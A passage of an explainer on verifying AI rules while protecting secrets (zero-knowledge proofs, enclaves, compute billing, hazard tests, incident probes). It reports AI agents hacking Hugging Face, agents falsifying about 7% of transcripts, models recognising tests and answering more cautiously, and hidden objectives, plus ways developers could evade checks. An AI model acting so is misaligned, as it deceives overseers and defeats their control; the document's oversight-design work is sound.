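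A proof about one training run can't rule out another in an undeclared data centre either, so the problem of coverage remains. As with enclaves, the overseer also needs a record of every test attempt, so that the developer can't test many models and show only the proof for one that passed.

Finally, the statement being proved may not match what the rule is meant to require. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. A proof that the cars' software had produced the low readings would have been valid, even though the cars polluted more on the road. A model might likewise recognise a hazard test and answer more cautiously than usual. The marking program can also be wrong. If it treats any reply that begins with an apology as safe, a developer could prove a perfect score for a model that apologises and then gives dangerous instructions. Publishing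 the program before the test would let outsiders look for such mistakes.

### When the check needs a human judge or an experiment

A program can mark multiple-choice answers, but it may take an expert to judge whether a longer reply would help somebody build a weapon, and other claims need a laboratory experiment. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies checks that have to consult an outside source, such as an expert or an experiment. It proves that no method can make all such checks zero-knowledge, even if both sides spend much longer on the proof than the check itself would take.

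In one example, a company has used AI to design a drug and wants to convince a business partner that the molecule passes certain laboratory tests. The company wants to keep the molecule's structure secret, but a laboratory can't test a molecule without receiving it.

Imagine a table with one row for every possible molecule and one column for every test. A cell contains 0 if the molecule passes the test and 1 if it fails. The results are random, so one row gives no clue to the others, and the table is too large for anyone to search. The company claims to know a row that contains only zeros. Anyone can look up a cell, but only by naming its row, and the name of the row is the company's secret. The argument then goes as follows:

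1. Suppose there is a method that almost always convinces the partner of a true claim and almost never of a false one.
2. Take a table in which no row is all zeros, so the claim is false. A cheating company picks a row at random, pretends that its cells are all zeros, and otherwise follows the honest method.
3. Now take a second table that differs only in that row, which really is all zeros. An honest company that knew this row would send the partner exactly the same messages as the cheat.
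4. The partner has to reject the claim for the first table and accept it for the second. The messages are the same and so is every other row, so the partner can tell the two cases apart only by looking up the chosen row.
5. To look up that row, the partner has to know its name. An honest company following the method must therefore have given away its secret.

The partner ends up with the whole secret, so the argument also rules out methods that are allowed to leak part of it. But it doesn't show that every check involving an outside source must leak. The results in the table are random, whereas real experiments follow patterns, and some questions to an expert may reveal nothing valuable. The bubble detectors, for instance, were designed to compare two warheads without recording either design.

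Some researchers hope to supervise advanced AI through debate, in which two AI systems, at least one of them honest, argue in front of a judge. Chiesa and colleagues show that debate doesn't solve the privacy problem. If both systems know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only one knows it, the judge and the other system together are in the same position as the business partner, so the table argument applies to them.

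To fix this, they propose that the outside source sign each answer together with the question. The laboratory tests the molecule and gives the company signed results. The company then proves in zero knowledge that it has a molecule, that the laboratory signed results for it, and that those results meet the agreed standard. The partner needs only the laboratory's public key and never has to name the molecule. A prover who tried the cheat in the table argument would now fail, because they could pretend that a row was all zeros but couldn't forge the signatures.

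In the hazard test, an expert could read the model's replies and sign a verdict on each. The developer would then prove that the committed model wrote all 100 replies and that the expert signed "safe" for at least 90. This would keep the replies hidden from the regulator and the weights hidden from the expert.

However, the expert would see the questions and replies, and the laboratory would see the molecule, so each would need a duty of confidentiality and protection against theft. The regulator would also have to trust the signer to give honest verdicts and keep the signing key safe.

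The theorem assumes that the source always gives the same answer to the same question, but a human judge may not. An expert might call a borderline reply dangerous on Monday and safe on Friday, so a developer could keep resubmitting the reply until it got the verdict it wanted. To prevent this, the expert could record the hash of each reply they judge and refuse to judge the same reply twice.

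## Choosing and combining the methods for a given rule

A zero-knowledge proof can cover questions whose answers no program can grade if an expert signs verdicts on them, but both sides then have to trust the expert. Other ways of limiting what an overseer learns have similar trade-offs, because each requires somebody to rely on a new person, machine or record.

| Method | Claims it can settle | The most the overseer learns | Whom the developer must trust | Whom the overseer must trust | How a breach would show | Readiness in late 2026 |
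|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written demand with legal limits | Facts in existing records, such as dates and totals | Everything in the files it receives | The overseer, its computer security and future legislators | Whoever keeps the records | Developer: the files don't match the originals. Overseer: a disclosure log or a public leak | In use |
| Managed site visit | The number of chips, intact seals, whether copies match originals | Whatever inspectors see or overhear | The inspectors and their employer | The hosts, who may have moved things beforehand | Developer: a broken seal or a refusal in the report. Overseer: a forbidden device, but memory leaves no trace | Usable, but takes a lot of staff time |
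| Embedded evaluators | Whether staff follow a policy, why something went wrong | Almost anything an employee could learn | The evaluators, including after they leave | The developer's files and tools, and staff candour | Developer: gaps in files or conflicting accounts. Overseer: a log of opened files or a traced leak | First agreements since autumn 2026 |
| Secure enclave | The result of an agreed program on secret data, which software a server loaded | The agreed result, plus anything that faulty code lets out | The chip maker, the code reviewers and whoever guards the machine | The same people | Either side: the attestation doesn't match. A physical attack may leave no trace | Works for model tests, rare in live services |
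| Zero-knowledge proof | The result of an exact calculation on committed files | That the claim is true, plus public details such as the model's layout | The mathematics and the proof software | The same, plus whoever vouches for the committed files | Developer: no valid proof. Overseer: a record of too many questions | Affordable for occasional model tests, unbuilt for large training runs |

The last column rules out some attractive methods. For example, a proof that a training run stayed under a limit would reveal almost nothing else, but nobody has built one for a leading model. An overseer should therefore list the methods that can settle the claim it is checking today and pick the one that reveals least.

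A rule will usually need more than one method. Harack and colleagues point out that every verification tool is imperfect, and recommend combining tools so that each addresses the weaknesses of another. The methods should not be prone to the same failure, since two enclaves from one chip maker, for example, could share a fault.

### Four questions for an invented regulator

Suppose a national regulator oversees a developer that rents its chips from a cloud company and runs a public chat service. The law caps training runs at 10²⁵ operations. It also requires a secret hazard test before each release, requires filters on all user traffic, and lets the regulator investigate serious incidents.

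To check the limit on computation, the regulator starts with the cloud company's bills. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable now, since cloud companies already track the number of chips and hours in order to charge for them. Suppose the developer rented 10,000 chips for 10 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Ten days is 864,000 seconds, so even at full speed the chips could have performed only:

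10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 864,000 = 8.64 × 10²⁴ operations

Any run on those chips must have stayed under the limit, and the regulator has learned nothing about the model, code or data. But the developer could have done part of the training elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that a developer could disguise a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations as 58 runs of 10²². The regulator therefore asks the other large cloud companies about the developer and sends inspectors to any data centre the developer owns. Under a proposal by Egan and Heim, cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of the limit, without looking at the customer's data or code.

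The hazard test needs an enclave, because a zero-knowledge proof would show the developer the questions. The regulator learns only how many of 500 prompts the model failed, not whether customers get the same model with the same settings. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks before release, tests versions as close as possible to the ones customers will use, including their tools and reasoning settings. After release, the regulator can send the same harmless prompts to the tested model and, from ordinary accounts, to the public service, then compare the answers statistically. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends statistical signatures for this purpose.

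Attestation would be the least revealing way to check the filters on live traffic, but few AI services offer it yet. Until more do, the regulator can ask the developer for daily totals of the requests it billed and the verdicts its filter gave. The regulator also uses ordinary accounts to send dangerous requests that the filter reliably blocks. If 2% of requests skipped the filter, 150 test requests would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that skipped it.

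The developer must not be able to recognise those accounts. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search its public Ad Library for scam advertisements. A company that knows what an overseer will search for can clean up those results and leave the rest alone.

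Test accounts can't reveal servers that the developer never declared, so inspectors also compare the chips running in the data centre with the declared servers. The regulator should count only verdicts from filters separate from the model. According to *Beyond Training*, customers can remove a model's internal safeguards by fine-tuning it, but controls outside the model can survive.

A regulator can't write a precise question about the cause of an incident until it knows roughly what happened. It first demands the developer's own incident report, but it will probably need to send investigators into the company too. Sending investigators reveals more than any other method in the table, so the regulator limits it to a small team, one incident and a fixed period.

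Limits that are too tight can leave an incident's cause unexplained. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its outside investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, while OpenAI's own 37-page report also covered what happened before and after. The investigators didn't see that report before publication, and checking it was outside their scope. Goyal and colleagues add that they could not query the main model involved. They also cite an experiment in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, but a team that could only send queries did not. The regulator's investigators should therefore be able to examine the model as well as the logs.

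The logs may be false even if the developer is honest. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The falsifications were all small in scale and made it look as though the agents had run different commands. Hashing a transcript afterwards would only preserve the false version. The developer therefore needs a second record from equipment that the agents can't control, such as the servers that receive their commands.

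The regulator also has to find out that an incident happened. Goyal and colleagues note that California's SB 53 didn't require a report of the Hugging Face attack, because its narrow definition of a critical safety incident excludes what a model does during an evaluation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends whistleblower programmes and anonymous channels for reporting incidents.

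### When the first answer is inconclusive

Suppose the cloud bills show that the developer rented the 10,000 chips for 30 days instead of 10. At full speed they could have performed about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the limit. The developer says the run took 9 × 10²⁴, or about 35% of what the chips could do. If they actually ran at 40%, the total was 1.04 × 10²⁵ and the developer broke the rule. The bills can't distinguish these cases, so the regulator moves to a site visit and gives its reasons:

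> The cloud company's bills allow for up to 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so they cannot show whether your training run stayed within 10²⁵. Two inspectors will read the run's training log at your office, pick 200 entries at random, and compare them with the chips' own operation counts. They will take away only the total and the number of mismatches. Their permission to inspect ends after 10 working days. We will delete the bills 30 days after the case and any appeal end, and keep only our finding. You may object within 5 working days to the official named below, who has no part in this investigation.

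NVIDIA's H100 chips already have counters for this, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. But NVIDIA designed them for debugging, and a determined cheat might be able to alter them. If the entries don't match, the regulator could ask a sealed computer to repeat some of the training steps, as Jin and colleagues did for fine-tuning. Checking a leading model's whole training run this way would be new.

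When the regulator's permission for access expires, it must write a new reason before it continues. But a developer shouldn't gain from doubt it caused. If the developer has lost the training log needed to check a claim, the regulator can, without further access, treat the claim as unproved and withhold permission to release the model.

The hazard test can also be inconclusive, for example if the model's replies suggest that it is withholding knowledge. The next level of access would let the enclave record one of the model's hidden layers. Whether an auditor needs this depends on the model. In simulated lie-detection audits by Goyal and colleagues, probes given only the text scored 0.78 on Mistral but 0.91 on Gemma. If a law set the level of access after trials on Gemma, an auditor of Mistral might get too little access.

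### A developer that cheats

Suppose the developer breaks all the rules and splits a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, doing half on rented chips at home and half abroad through a company with a different name. The bills at home would look normal, so nothing would trigger a site visit. The regulator would catch this only if the foreign cloud company or an employee reported it, or if a random inspection found that the run at home had started from already trained weights. The regulator should therefore inspect some training logs even when the bills look normal. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests bounties for whistleblowers who disclose hidden computing.

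A developer could submit an unusually cautious version of its model for the hazard test. Comparing that version's answers to harmless prompts with the usual version's would probably expose a different model, but not a small change that affects only dangerous requests. To look for such a change, the regulator can add to the comparison some hazard questions that it no longer needs to keep secret.

The developer then switches off the filter for one large customer and invents enough verdicts to make the daily totals match. The regulator's tests don't reveal this because its test accounts don't belong to that customer, and inspectors find nothing odd because the servers are all on the declared list. The regulator probably wouldn't find out until an insider spoke up or the developer had to run its service in attested enclaves.

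A developer might delete its most embarrassing logs after an incident. If it had to publish hashes of its logs every day, the regulator could show that some were missing and fine the developer, but investigators still couldn't read the deleted logs.

The invented regulator's design is closest to the second of the four levels of assurance described in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At that level, auditors with months of access can detect careless practices, gaps between policy and practice, and cherry-picked test results, but not hidden training runs or sophisticated fraud. According to the paper, the two higher levels were not yet feasible in January 2026, but with heavy investment the highest, which is meant to withstand deliberate deception, might be possible by late 2027.

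### An overseer that asks for too much

Suppose the developer is honest, but an official at the regulator wants to learn its training method. The official could call a clear result inconclusive to justify a site visit. If the bills show at most 8.64 × 10²⁴ operations, anyone who checks the official's written reason can see that the result was clear. A reason such as "the model's answers seemed evasive" is much harder to refute, so the rules should, where possible, use numbers to define which results allow the next level of access. Even then, the check works only if the reviewing official is willing to overrule a colleague.

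In the enclave, the official could add code that copies details of the model into the results. The developer's reviewers should find it, and the attestation would expose any change made after their review. But if the reviewers missed the code, the attestation would still be valid.

Inspectors who read the training log may remember how the developer trained the model, and searching them at the exit can't detect that. During an incident investigation, a log of opened files would show that someone had looked at unrelated projects, but not whom they told afterwards. Baker and colleagues suggest using AI agents as auditors, because people can wipe an agent's memory, but in 2025 they were unsure when agents would be capable and reliable enough. METR has since used agents to read most of the transcripts in an investigation, but those agents ran on the developer's own model. *Mechanisms to Verify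 International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that the two sides build an evaluation agent together, so that both can trust it.

The regulator could also break its promise to delete the bills, or pass them to another agency, and the developer might never find out. The developer could give each recipient a slightly different version of a document so that it could trace a leaked copy, but this helps only if the leak becomes public. The best protection is that the regulator never received anything more valuable than bills, totals and test scores.

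### A regulator, a hired auditor and a rival state

A domestic regulator can fine a developer, obtain records from cloud companies, and enter a data centre (with a judge's permission if the law requires it). These powers make simple methods more reliable, and the developer can challenge the regulator in court. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists cloud records and enclave attestation among the mechanisms best suited to domestic regulation. The regulator and the developer usually have little reason to suspect a chip maker of helping the other side cheat, though a European regulator would be relying mainly on American companies.

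A hired auditor has only the powers its contract gives it. It can refuse to approve a claim, or it can describe the missing evidence in its report, but it can't force a cloud company to hand over bills. The contract should therefore have the cloud company send the bills directly to the auditor, so that the developer can't edit them. The enclave test works much as it does for a regulator, because both sides check the attestation themselves. For an incident, the auditor needs a right of access that the developer agreed to beforehand.

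An auditor chosen and paid by the developer may also hesitate to ask for the next level of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* would require someone other than the developer to pay the auditor at its third level of assurance. Official standards are still developing. The EU AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, sought advice on how independent and qualified outside evaluators of the riskiest general-purpose models should be.

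When two states are rivals, no court can order the developer's government to open a data centre or punish the other government for stealing a secret. Neither side can rely on chips made in the other's country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that even a powerful state could not realistically alter thousands of finished chips one by one. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacture is the more serious danger, because it would affect every chip in a production run.

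The four checks would therefore change. Cloud bills would be almost useless, because the state being checked could order its companies to falsify them. Inspectors would have to count chips on site, and satellite images could help find undeclared data centres. The hazard test would need a jointly guarded machine or computers supplied by both sides. If the two states can accept that the developer sees the questions, a zero-knowledge proof would become more attractive, because it doesn't depend on a chip maker. For the filters, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a data centre trusted by both sides could rerun the safety classifier on some requests.

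Baker and colleagues note that a state may consider an independent inspection body less likely than a rival to steal information. They also note that publishing the design of the checks lets both sides look for flaws but helps a cheat find ways round them. Openness seems better for the software and machines, since neither state would trust a device it couldn't examine, but the test questions can stay secret. An incident investigation inside the other state's laboratory would be the hardest check to agree on, and the two governments might have to settle for shared incident reports.

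### Money, staff and delay

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives very uncertain cost estimates. An audit at its lowest level, which takes a few weeks to a few months, might cost $300,000 to $600,000. One at the second level might cost $1 million or more, and continuous oversight at the higher levels might cost several million dollars a year. Computing is usually a small part of the cost. Enclaves slow ordinary queries by a few per cent, and a proof for 100 long answers costs a few dollars.

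Staff time and delay matter more. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck in early enclave trials. They hope standard attestation will eventually need almost no human effort, like the padlock a web browser shows for an encrypted connection. Until then, the invented regulator can approve one hazard-test program in advance, use it for every developer and review only the changes. It can also agree on the terms of an investigation before any incident, so that on the first day it only needs to order the developer to preserve its logs and hand over their hashes.

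Each extra level of access adds to the delay. The site visit in the example could take three weeks, with 5 working days for objections and 10 for the inspection. If the developer has to wait for the result before releasing its model, it may try to finish sooner by offering to show the inspectors more than they need. The regulator should refuse such offers unless the extra information bears on the claim, because it would have to protect any information it accepted.

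Smaller developers can afford much less. A $450,000 audit would take 9% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $5 million, but only 0.009% if it is $5 billion. The least revealing checks are often the cheapest. A small company that rents its chips can use its bills to show that it is far below the computation limit. The regulator could pay for the enclave and the code review, and charge the company only for running its model. If the company sells its service through a large cloud platform, the platform could run the filter and report the totals for all its customers.

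Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, because a company with ten employees can fine-tune a powerful model that somebody else trained. The regulator could give every developer the cheap checks and reserve site visits and inside investigations for unexplained results, serious incidents and a few random cases. The regulator should pay for the random visits and investigations, since a small company picked at random did nothing to cause them.
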